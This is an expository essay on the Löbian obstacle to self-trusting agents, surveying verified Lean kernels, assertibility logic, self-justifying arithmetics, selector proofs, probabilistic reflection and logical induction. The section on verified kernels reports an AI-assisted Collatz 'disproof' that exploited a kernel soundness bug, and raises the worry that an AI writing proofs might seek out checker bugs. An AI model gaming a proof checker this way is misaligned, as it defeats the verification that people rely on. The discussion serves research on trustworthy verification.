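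ZFC with n + 1 inaccessible cardinals proves that ZFC with n of them is consistent, since the sets below the largest one form a model. Lean can therefore prove that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for each particular n. But it cannot prove the single statement that this holds for every n, because by Carneiro's 2019 result that statement would imply Lean's own consistency. Similarly, T_ω proves that each particular Tₙ is consistent but cannot prove the single statement that they all are.

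### What the verified checkers assume

The MetaCoq project has used Rocq to verify a checker for a type theory very close to Rocq's own. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes the checker as correct and complete, meaning that it accepts exactly the expressions the rules allow. However, *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes that the proof assumes normalization, which means that every well-typed expression can be simplified to a final form in finitely many steps. The checker compares expressions by simplifying them, so if normalization failed, it might run forever.

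Normalization also implies consistency. Any proof of a contradiction would simplify to a final form, but no proof in final form proves a contradiction. If Rocq is consistent, it therefore cannot prove normalization for its full theory. In 1997, Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner used Coq to prove normalization for a weaker system, the Calculus of Constructions, which lacks Coq's inductive types and its hierarchy of universes. Harrison's result about HOL without infinity was also about a weaker system.

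An earlier version of *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) pointed out that MetaCoq also relied on the kernel's guard checker without verifying it. The guard checker, which ensures that recursive definitions terminate, had been a source of bugs.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Normalization fails for Lean, so the checker limits the number of nested calls and reports an error when it reaches the limit. This limit may cause it to reject a valid proof, but never to accept an invalid one.

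Carneiro has proved parts of this checker correct, and found and fixed one soundness bug in the process. The published version still had two large gaps. It relied on the unproved conjecture that all types of a given expression are equivalent, because the 2019 proof of this contained an error. It also lacked a theory of inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to construct their members.

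The second gap mattered in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It exploited a missing check in the official kernel's handling of inductive types. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the logic was not at fault. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied this part from the official kernel and had not yet verified it. An outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

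Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the incident as evidence against relying on independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers are therefore useful, but they can't rule out bugs as a proof of correctness can.

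### A verified kernel for Lean

In October 2026 Lean began to include con-leche, the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The theorem states that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming the set theory used for the model is consistent. De Moura expected the verification of Lean4Lean to be complete within a few months.

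Con-leche was soon used to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared in November 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche and nanoda accepted the full proof. Lean4Lean accepted all of the proof's 175,187 compiled modules.

The consistency theorem covers con-leche's algorithm, but not the compiler that translates it or the system that runs it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a second programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows that bugs outside the kernel are a real danger. It gives a short, meaningless proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a fault in how Lean extracts pieces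 of text.

A kernel also cannot check whether a formal sentence means what its author intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland confirmed through a separate comparison that the theorems matched the statements people wanted to prove.

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so Harrison's worry about circularity also applies here. His argument that a bug would be unlikely to affect exactly this proof is weaker when an AI writes the proof, because the AI might look for bugs to exploit. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent do this to Lean without being asked, and considered the concern theoretical. Harrison also suggested checking the proof with several different programs, which guards against both accidental and deliberate errors.

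A verified kernel greatly helps people who trust the set theory but worry about mistakes in the code, which have caused most of the known failures. It does very little for people who doubt the logic, because the proof uses that logic and an assumption at least as strong as its consistency. Similarly, an agent that builds a successor may be able to prove, in its own theory, that the successor's proof checker works correctly, but this does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

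## The view that the logic of self-trust should change

The Löbian obstacle comes from the logic, not from the program that checks proofs. Gödel's and Löb's theorems rely on the derivability conditions, the diagonal lemma and enough arithmetic to describe proofs. To trust theories as strong as its own, an agent could therefore stay with one theory and give up either one of these assumptions or the usual way of stating what it wants to prove.

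### Assertibility in place of provability

Weaver proposes that agents reason about which sentences are *assertible*. A sentence is assertible if someone could have a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics, the justification is a proof in the informal sense, an argument that really establishes its conclusion, and not a derivation in some fixed formal system. Write ■A for "A is assertible", and keep □A for "the theory proves A". The predicate ■ may apply to sentences that contain ■. It has six axioms:

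1. ■(A ∨ B) ↔ (■A ∨ ■B)
2. ■(A ∧ B) ↔ (■A ∧ ■B)
3. If ■A(n) for some number n, then ■(there is an n such that A(n)).
4. ■(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, ■A(n)
5. ■(A → B) → (■A → ■B)
6. A → ■A

The sixth axiom, *capture*, is justified by the idea that a proof of A must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has one can also show that A is assertible. Formal provability does not obey axiom 4, since a theory can prove each A(n) without proving that A(n) holds for every n.

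In return, Weaver gives up the *release* axiom, ■A → A, because adopting it would mean trusting all proofs at once, including proofs that use release. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences containing ■, so one may not assume that a sentence is either assertible or not. The validity of one supposed proof could depend on a second, whose validity depends on the first, and then there may be no justification for calling either proof valid or invalid. Classical logic still applies to purely arithmetical sentences.

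The liar sentence shows why both restrictions are necessary. Let L be equivalent to ¬■L. If L holds, then ■L holds by capture, but so does ¬■L. So ¬L holds, and ■¬L follows by capture. The reasoning stops here, without a contradiction. With release, ■L would imply L, which is false, so ¬■L would hold. But ¬■L is equivalent to L, which contradicts ¬L. With excluded middle, either ■L or ¬■L would hold. If ■L holds, then both L and ¬L are assertible, and so is 0 = 1. If ¬■L holds, then so does L, which contradicts ¬L, and anything follows, including that 0 = 1 is assertible.

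### A theory that affirms its own assertible soundness

Let S be a theory that extends PA. The theory S■ has the axioms of S, induction for formulas that contain ■, and the six axioms above. It also has a *jump axiom*, which states that all these other axioms are assertible. S■ then proves the single sentence "everything S■ proves is assertible":

1. The jump axiom states that the other axioms are assertible.
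2. The jump axiom is itself assertible, by capture.
3. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B, by axiom 5. (Axiom 4 extends this to sentences with universal quantifiers in front.)
4. By induction on the lines of a proof, every line is assertible.

CT proves in much the same way that all theorems of PA, a weaker theory, are true, whereas S■ proves this about its own theorems.

S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can prove that, for every n, it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S■". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and axiom 4 combines them into ■Con(S■).

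This is weaker than it may sound. By Gödel's theorem, S■ still cannot prove Con(S■). It does not even prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Capture and axiom 5 imply the derivability conditions for ■, so by Löb's theorem S■ proves ■A → A only if it proves A. The axioms are even compatible with every sentence being assertible, since any model of S becomes a model of S■ if we let ■ hold of every sentence.

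The assurance that ■ means something has to come from outside the system. Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false arithmetical sentence, then S■ does not prove A, ■A, ■■A or any longer sentence of this form. To prove this, Weaver counts false arithmetical sentences as false at stage 0, and ■A as false at stage i + 1 if A is false at stage i. Weaver extends this to compound sentences, then checks that no axiom ever becomes false and that modus ponens never leads to a false sentence. Consistency of S is not enough. If S is U = PA + ¬Con(PA), then S■ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, and hence that 0 = 1 is assertible.

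### Acting on what is assertible

An agent that uses S■ follows the *box rule*: whenever A permits an action, ■A permits it too. This handles the four trust problems that Weaver had described:

- **Naturalistic and reflective trust.** If the agent knows that S■ proves A, it can infer ■A and act, without seeing the proof.
- **Reflectively coherent trust.** If S■ proves A(n) for every n, then every A(n) is assertible. By axiom 4, so is "for every n, A(n)".
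- **Disjunctive trust.** From "A, or S■ proves A", the agent infers "A or ■A". By capture, both cases give ■A.

In the MIRI interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver imagines a builder who must be sure that a spaceship will not explode. The builder can prove that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the ship is safe, and that if the hypothesis is false, a proof of the ship's safety exists. Nobody knew in 2014 whether the hypothesis was true, but under the box rule the ship's safety was assertible either way.

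The box rule does not permit too much, unlike the self-referential standard that ended up accepting every action, because S■ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, at least if S is sound. The rule lets the agent act on proofs it hasn't seen, but the agent never comes to believe their conclusions. The agent also cannot prove that this permission is safe, although its designers can know that it is.

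### Delegation and the infinite constants

Approving a successor is harder than accepting a theorem. ■⁹G is G with the assertibility operator ■ applied nine times. Suppose the parent performs an action b only if it can prove Do(b) → ■⁹G, and the successor requires a proof of Do(b) → ■⁸G. Whatever the successor proves is assertible, and when it performs b, Do(b) is also assertible, by capture. So ■⁸G is assertible, which is what ■⁹G means, and the parent can approve the successor.

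The successor can approve an agent that requires seven layers, and so on. Unlike agents in the hierarchy of theories, these agents all reason in the same theory, so they lose no mathematics from one generation to the next. But the line still ends, in this example after nine successors. Accepting any finite number of layers would not prevent this, because the parent could not establish a particular number in advance.

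For an endless line of agents, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The nth agent requires κₙ layers. No natural numbers satisfy all these axioms, because they would have to decrease forever, but any finite number of the axioms can be satisfied together. Adding them all to a consistent S therefore produces no contradiction. Every agent can approve the next. All the agents have the same strength, because renaming the constants turns one agent's reasoning into another's.

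Weaver assumes that two results carry over to the theory with these constants: that it proves all its theorems assertible, and that it never proves a falsehood assertible. They cannot both carry over. The theory proves κ₁ > 0, κ₁ > 1, κ₁ > 2 and so on, and it can prove that it proves them all. By the first result, all of them are assertible. Axiom 4 then makes "κ₁ is greater than every number" assertible. But κ₁ is itself a number in this theory, so "κ₁ > κ₁" is assertible, and then so is everything else, which means every agent in the line could approve any action.

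The finite lines don't have this problem. Neither does parametric polymorphism, whose axioms do not imply that κ is greater than any particular number. In the MIRI interview, Weaver preferred parametric polymorphism among the available approaches, but felt that "something essential is missing" from the way researchers had posed the problem. Weaver also mentioned a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that makes precise the idea that only nonstandard solutions are possible. The theorem concerns procrastination, where an agent that may hand its goal to an exact copy has to worry that the copy will do the same, and so on forever.

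### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe ideal reasoners with modal logics, in which Kφ means that the agent knows φ and Bφ that it believes φ. Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics collapse if the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences. People can understand such sentences, and the usual definition of common knowledge already relies on one ("φ, and everybody knows this sentence"). The main principles for knowledge are:

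- **Distribution:** K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- **Necessitation:** if the logic proves φ, it also proves Kφ.
- **Truth:** Kφ → φ.
- **Positive introspection:** Kφ → KKφ.
- **Negative introspection:** ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ.

Distribution, necessitation and positive introspection are the three derivability conditions, with knowledge in place of provability. Together with self-reference, they imply Löb's theorem: if the agent knows that Kφ → φ, it knows φ. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has these three principles plus truth (Kφ → φ) and negative introspection. Truth and necessitation imply that the agent knows Kφ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence, true or false. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's logic, S4, drops negative introspection but fails in the same way.

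The standard logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs but requires that the agent never believe a contradiction. This requirement, ¬B⊥, is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes B⊥ → ⊥ by necessitation, so by Löb's theorem it also believes ⊥, which the logic rules out. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief fails for both.

Ahrenbach offers two "Löb-safe" logics that give up both kinds of introspection. They keep distribution, necessitation and truth for knowledge. Beliefs obey distribution and never include a contradiction, and the agent believes whatever it knows. The first logic adds "reasonable belief", meaning that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second replaces this with the weaker "supported belief", meaning that such an agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ.

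But both logics are still inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. Let λ be the sentence "the agent does not know λ", so that λ ↔ ¬Kλ.

1. If Kλ, then λ by truth, and therefore ¬Kλ. So ¬Kλ.
2. This is equivalent to λ, so the logic proves λ.
3. By necessitation, Kλ, which contradicts step 1.

Richard Montague published a version of this argument in 1963. It uses only truth and necessitation, so giving up introspection does not avoid it. Ahrenbach shows with small models that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms of the new logics, but these models contain no self-referential sentences. S5 also has such models, so it would pass the same test.

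Giving up positive introspection makes a consistent logic of belief possible. The truth predicate in Friedman and Sheard's theory obeys distribution, necessitation and consistency, and the theory is consistent even though it allows self-reference. But blocking Löb's theorem in this way still doesn't let an agent trust its beliefs in general. Suppose the agent believes Bφ → φ for every φ, and let μ be the sentence "the agent does not believe μ". The agent then believes that if it believes μ, it doesn't believe μ, so it believes that it doesn't believe μ. That is μ, so the logic proves Bμ. By necessitation, the agent also believes that it does believe μ, so its beliefs contradict each other.

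For knowledge, one has to give up either necessitation or the truth principle, which says that what is known must be true. Ahrenbach considered giving up the truth principle but thought that this would need a serious philosophical defence, since nearly everyone accepts it. Weaver's assertibility predicate also lacks a truth principle, but this seems less strange because "assertible" is not an everyday word like "knows".

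### Arithmetics that cannot prove multiplication total

Dan Willard gave up some arithmetic instead. Willard's theories have no symbol for multiplication. They express "x times y is z" with a formula and can prove familiar laws about it, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Willard adds an axiom stating that the whole theory, including this axiom, is consistent. The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom possible, and the theory then proves its own consistency in one line. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, but Willard showed that these weaker theories remain consistent.

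Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow quickly. Doubling a number n times adds n binary digits, while squaring it n times multiplies its number of digits by 2ⁿ. Roughly, a proof with n steps that uses multiplication can show that there are numbers large enough to code proofs of its own length. With addition alone, the numbers a proof reaches are too small to code proofs that long, so the theory can't carry out Gödel's argument.

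Willard's theories also restrict what counts as a proof. Their consistency statements concern semantic tableaux, a method that proves a sentence by showing that every attempt to construct a counterexample fails. Tableau proofs do not use modus ponens, so the shortest proof of B can be far longer than the proofs of A and A → B combined. As a result, the second derivability condition no longer holds.

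According to *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013), Willard's method can start from any theory A in the right language. The resulting system proves all of A's Pi-1 theorems and that no Pi-1 sentence and its negation both have tableau proofs of a certain kind. These proofs may use simple lemmas, but if slightly more complex lemmas are allowed, the system can no longer prove itself consistent. Most such systems also lose this ability if they include the axiom that every two numbers have a product.

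*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) shows that whether a system can prove its own consistency can depend on the type of proof considered. For one base theory, no consistent extension can prove its own consistency for tableau proofs, but at least one can for Herbrand-style proofs, which may be exponentially longer. Some of the systems can prove that a version of a computer's floating-point multiplication always gives a result, although they can't prove the same for whole-number multiplication.

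An agent that used one of these systems could prove that a successor with the same system is consistent, but it could not prove that a program for multiplying whole numbers always produces an answer. Consistency also may not be enough, because the agent needs to know that what its successor proves is *true*. The usual argument that a consistent theory proves only true Pi-1 sentences turns a failed check into a proof inside the theory, and the code of that proof can be too large for these systems to prove that it exists.

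### Consistency as a series of statements

Sergei Artemov leaves PA and its logic unchanged and instead gives up the sentence Con(PA) as the way to express consistency. Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that Hilbert thought of consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation: "derivation D does not contain 0 = 1". A *selector proof* of such a series has two parts:

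- a *selector*, which is a program that takes n and outputs a proof in PA of the nth statement
- a *verifier*, which is a proof in PA that the selector succeeds for every n

Mathematicians often prove an infinite list of theorems by explaining how to derive any of them. Strong induction in PA, for example, is such a list, with one theorem for each formula, and the textbook proof works this way.

PA has a selector proof of its own consistency. Given a derivation D, the selector constructs a proof in PA as follows:

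1. Let C be the conjunction of all lines of D. PA proves C, because D already derives every line.
2. Choose a partial truth predicate that covers sentences as complex as C. PA proves that C is true in this sense.
3. PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense.
4. So PA proves that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

More complex derivations require more complex truth predicates, so these proofs do not combine into a single proof of Con(PA). But PA can prove that the procedure always works.

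T_ω, the first infinite stage of the consistency progression over PA, is an even simpler example. Any derivation in T_ω belongs to some Tₙ, and Con(Tₙ) is an axiom of T_ω. Artemov accepts this as a selector proof that T_ω is consistent, although T_ω does not prove Con(T_ω).

To support using the series instead of the sentence, Artemov points out in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) that adding the whole series to PA yields nothing new, while adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory. PA also has nonstandard models in which Con(PA) is false because some infinite "number" counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, though no real derivation has such a code. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency, and in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) adds that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

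That conclusion is hard to accept. If the variables range over the ordinary natural numbers, as people who use PA intend, then Con(PA) means exactly that no derivation in PA ends in a contradiction. Nonstandard models show that PA is too weak to prove this, as they do for every other true sentence that PA can't prove. The verifier instead establishes that, for every n, PA *proves* that n does not code a contradiction. To conclude from this that no n codes a contradiction, we must assume that what PA proves is true.

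### Whether selector proofs are too easy to find

The philosopher Riki Heck objected that even inconsistent theories pass a test like this. A theory weaker than PA can show that for every n, PA + (0 = 1) proves "n does not code a contradiction". Either a calculation proves this or the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, as in Weaver's argument about reflectively coherent trust. Artemov replied in the same exchange, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), that this was not the proposal. Artemov later described a selector that works this way and called its proofs "fake". Such a selector proves the series but not consistency, because if a derivation did contain a contradiction, the selector would use that contradiction to prove that it didn't. A genuine selector must show why each derivation is free of contradictions.

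But the genuine selector also works for inconsistent theories. Artemov applies the four steps to any theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, and none of them requires the theory to be consistent. For example, PA + (0 = 1) has a derivation D of 0 = 1. The theory proves every line of D, proves that all the lines are true, and proves that 0 = 1 is not true. The selector therefore produces a formally correct proof that D does not contain 0 = 1, although D does contain it.

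Artemov answers a similar objection by saying that the informal argument comes first, and that it would fail for an inconsistent theory. Formalising it only confirms that it uses no assumptions from outside the theory. But the informal argument uses the theory's own axioms, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts them. Artemov grants that the value of the proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

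### Just below uniform reflection

The exact strength of selector proofs is undisputed. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, reports a result first noted by Aleksandar Ignjatović, that T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this condition holds trivially. If W is T + Con(T), a selector proof would mean that T + Con(T) proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So selector proofs do not reach even the first step of the hierarchy. Gadsby also shows that repeating the construction, by giving a selector proof that a selector proof exists, proves nothing more.

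Selector proofs can still establish series whose general statements PA cannot prove. For example, PA has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA with uniform reflection added proves the general statement of every such series. Gadsby also compares ordinary and selector proofs by the height of the corresponding ω-rule proofs. PA proves a sentence exactly when it can verify an ω-rule proof of it with some fixed height below ε₀, while for selector proofs the height may be ε₀ itself.

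In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Artemov uses another of Gadsby's observations to identify which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out. A selector proof is *compact* if all the proofs it selects use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite parts, so every compact selector proof yields an ordinary proof of the general statement. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact selector proofs of PA's consistency. The selector described above is not compact, because its truth predicates require more and more induction axioms.

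Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the construction to ZF and its extensions, and distinguishes three grades of uniformity:

1. One program produces a proof of every statement in the series, by any method, including the "fake" one.
2. The program also identifies the finitely many axioms that a given derivation uses, and relies on T's proof that those axioms are consistent.
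3. T proves the single sentence Con(T).

Gödel's theorem excludes only the third grade. Grobner places selector proofs "just below uniform reflection", because they produce a proof for each case but do not allow the general step from "provable" to "true". The second grade makes Artemov's idea of a genuine selector precise, but inconsistent extensions of PA also reach it.

To approve a successor, an agent needs to infer "for every n, A(n)" from the fact that T proves A(n) for every n. A selector proof establishes only that fact, so the agent is in the same position as Weaver's machine, which cannot make the inference. PA does prove "if p is a proof of A, then A" for each particular p, but it does so by checking p. An agent can always check a proof it has been given, but when it builds a successor, it has to trust proofs that the successor has not yet found.

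## The view that agents should trust by probability instead of proof

An agent that cannot prove its successor's conclusions are true might still consider them very likely. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic belief. Using probabilities could therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle, if a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

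### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Let P(A) be the probability that a system gives to the sentence A, and suppose that the system can also reason about P. With a threshold of 1/2, the analogue of Löb's theorem would be: if the system proves "if P(A) ≥ 1/2, then A", then it proves A. A contradiction ⊥ is a counterexample:

1. The system proves ¬⊥, and also proves that P(¬⊥) is at least 0.9.
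2. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it proves that P(⊥) is at most 0.1.
3. It therefore refutes "P(⊥) ≥ 1/2".
4. A false statement implies everything, so the system proves "if P(⊥) ≥ 1/2, then ⊥".
5. The analogue of Löb's theorem would now let it prove ⊥, which a consistent system cannot do.

The same argument fails for provability at step 3, because refuting "T proves ⊥" means proving Con(T). A high probability for ¬⊥ implies a low probability for ⊥, but a proof of ¬⊥ in T does not yield a proof in T that ⊥ is unprovable.

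Löb's argument fails here because statements about probabilities need a margin of error. In the probabilistic version of the third derivability condition (□A → □□A), if P(A) ≥ 0.9, the system is nearly certain only that P(A) ≥ 0.9 − ε, where ε can be any positive number but not 0. The sentence S in Löb's proof now mentions a particular threshold. Because of the margin, the proof reaches its conclusion only for a slightly higher threshold, but its last steps need the two thresholds to match.

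### Probabilities that describe themselves

Later work built on a construction in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They wanted an alternative to Tarski's metalanguages and to Kripke's approach, which leaves some sentences without truth values. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that Kripke's approach leaves many properties of interest undefined, even in non-paradoxical cases. A probability between 0 and 1 carries more information than "undefined", and people already treat most meaningful claims as uncertain.

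The paper starts with a theory T, such as ZFC, and a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences. It requires P to be *coherent*. As *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains, this means we can distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of the language so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. The paper also adds a symbol to the language, again written P, so that sentences can describe these probabilities.

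P cannot meet the ideal condition that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b exactly when the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" has probability 1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, so G does too, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P(G) < 1" also has probability 1, so P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

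Christiano and colleagues therefore kept only one direction:

> For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" has probability 1.

Some sentence H is equivalent to "P(H) < 0.3". If P(H) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, so H would have probability 0. If P(H) were below 0.3, H would have probability 1. So P(H) is exactly 0.3. No contradiction follows, because 0.3 does not lie strictly inside any interval that ends at 0.3. The system assigns probability 1 to P(H) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but probability 0.3 to "P(H) < 0.3". It can determine its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

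The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem:

1. Take all coherent functions that give the axioms of T probability 1. Any mixture of two such functions is another, and any limit of such functions is another.
2. For each function Q in this set, let f(Q) consist of the functions that describe Q correctly. These give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b. At least one such function exists, because T places no restrictions on what the new symbol stands for.
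3. If a sequence of functions approaches Q, and functions describing them approach R, then R describes Q. This step needs open intervals: if Q(φ) is strictly inside an interval, so are all values close enough to it.
4. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that some Q belongs to f(Q). This Q describes itself correctly.

### What the self-describing function cannot do

The proof doesn't show how to compute the function P, and *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* points out that no program can compute coherent probabilities over logic. For a theory such as PA, a program for P would separate the sentences with probability above 1/2 from the rest. This would put all theorems on one side and all refutable sentences on the other, which no program can do. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* adds that choosing truth values for all sentences at random from any computable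 distribution gives an inconsistent result with probability 1. Yudkowsky therefore wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the Löbian obstacle remained. Removing it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

The function also cannot be certain of the general principle it satisfies. Suppose it gave probability 1 to its own coherence and to the reflection principle for all φ, a and b. Take G again, and reason inside the system:

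1. If P(G) < 1, then by the principle "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, so P(G) = 1. That is a contradiction, so P(G) = 1.
2. G is therefore false, since it is equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

The system is certain of this conclusion, so P(G) is in fact 0. But then the reflection principle makes the system certain that P(G) < 1, so P(G) is 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent system satisfying the principle must assign probability 0 to the principle and its own coherence both being true. The system therefore cannot become more confident in itself by conditioning on the principle. Some coherent functions assign probability 1 to both, but they do not satisfy the principle. The system can satisfy the principle only if it does not assert it, which parallels Gödel's second theorem.

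Philosophers who study self-referential probability face a similar choice. Montague showed that the truth principle and necessitation conflict, and *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) finds the pair suspect for probability 1 as well.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too much can put off its task forever. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent whose goal is that someone press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, as it is. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. The same reasoning applies at every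 later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

In their formal version, the agent presses the button by default and does something else only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. If its theory could assert its own soundness, the argument above would become a proof that waiting is just as good. If the theory is ZFC, the Löbian obstacle blocks this proof, and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an acceptable way around the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

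Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox returns in Christiano's probabilistic system, in nearly the same form as in systems based on proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows the difficulty in a simpler setting. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose each agent must press a button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it, and otherwise may press or not. If the oracle gives probability 1 at every step, no agent has to press the button, and the oracle's answers are consistent with one another even if no agent ever presses it.

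The mistake resembles the one in Herreshoff's descending theories, where each false theorem relied on a false theorem further down. Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's, and nothing ensures that any agent in the sequence acts.

The paradox shows that the system reaches a false conclusion from mutual trust, which is a reason for caution about its other conclusions, though some readers of the post doubted that this matters because nobody can pass a task on forever in real life. Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to goals for which very late actions make very little difference. Suppose each step of delay reduces the button's value by 1%. Pressing now is worth 1, while waiting is worth at most 0.99 even if the agent fully trusts its successor, so the agent presses. This restriction excludes goals that don't depend on timing, including the original one.

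### Logical induction

No program can compute Christiano's function, because it is coherent from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit. On each day n, the algorithm assigns probabilities Pₙ to sentences while a slow theorem prover lists the theorems of a theory such as PA.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a market price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so Pₙ(φ) = 0.4 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents on day n. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit. They proved that a computable logical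 inductor exists for every such theorem prover.

Many properties can be proved by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. Suppose a fast program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of which PA proves. If the price of φₙ on day n were well below $1 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by buying shares on those days and waiting for the proofs. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the proof appears only much later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

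A logical inductor over PA gains a limited kind of confidence in PA's consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to PA having no contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Each of these statements can be verified by a finite check, so PA proves them all. The inductor gains the same confidence about ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

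However, an inductor over PA never becomes certain of the general statement that PA is consistent. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), and the limiting probability of any such sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the probability went to 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total. Because PA never refutes the sentence, the shares might be worth any amount, and a logical inductor's prices cannot allow this. The inductor can give the general statement a probability, but the gap between proving each case and proving the general statement remains.

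If a consistent theory extends PA and a machine can list its axioms, a logical inductor over PA gives positive probability to all the axioms being true together. This covers much of the hierarchy, including every theory in a consistency progression along true ordinal notations. Conditioning on Con(PA) turns an inductor over PA into one over PA + Con(PA), so moving up a level is an ordinary change of belief. But U = PA + ¬Con(PA) is also consistent, so the inductor gives positive probability to the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

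### How a logical inductor trusts its later probabilities

A logical inductor's beliefs about its own current probabilities become accurate to within an error that shrinks to zero. Let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the probability of χₙ is below 0.8". As n grows, the probability of χₙ on day n approaches 0.8. The 2017 paper gives the example of a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". If you were confident that the claim was true, it would be false, and vice versa. Your confidence should settle so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will find it above or below that value.

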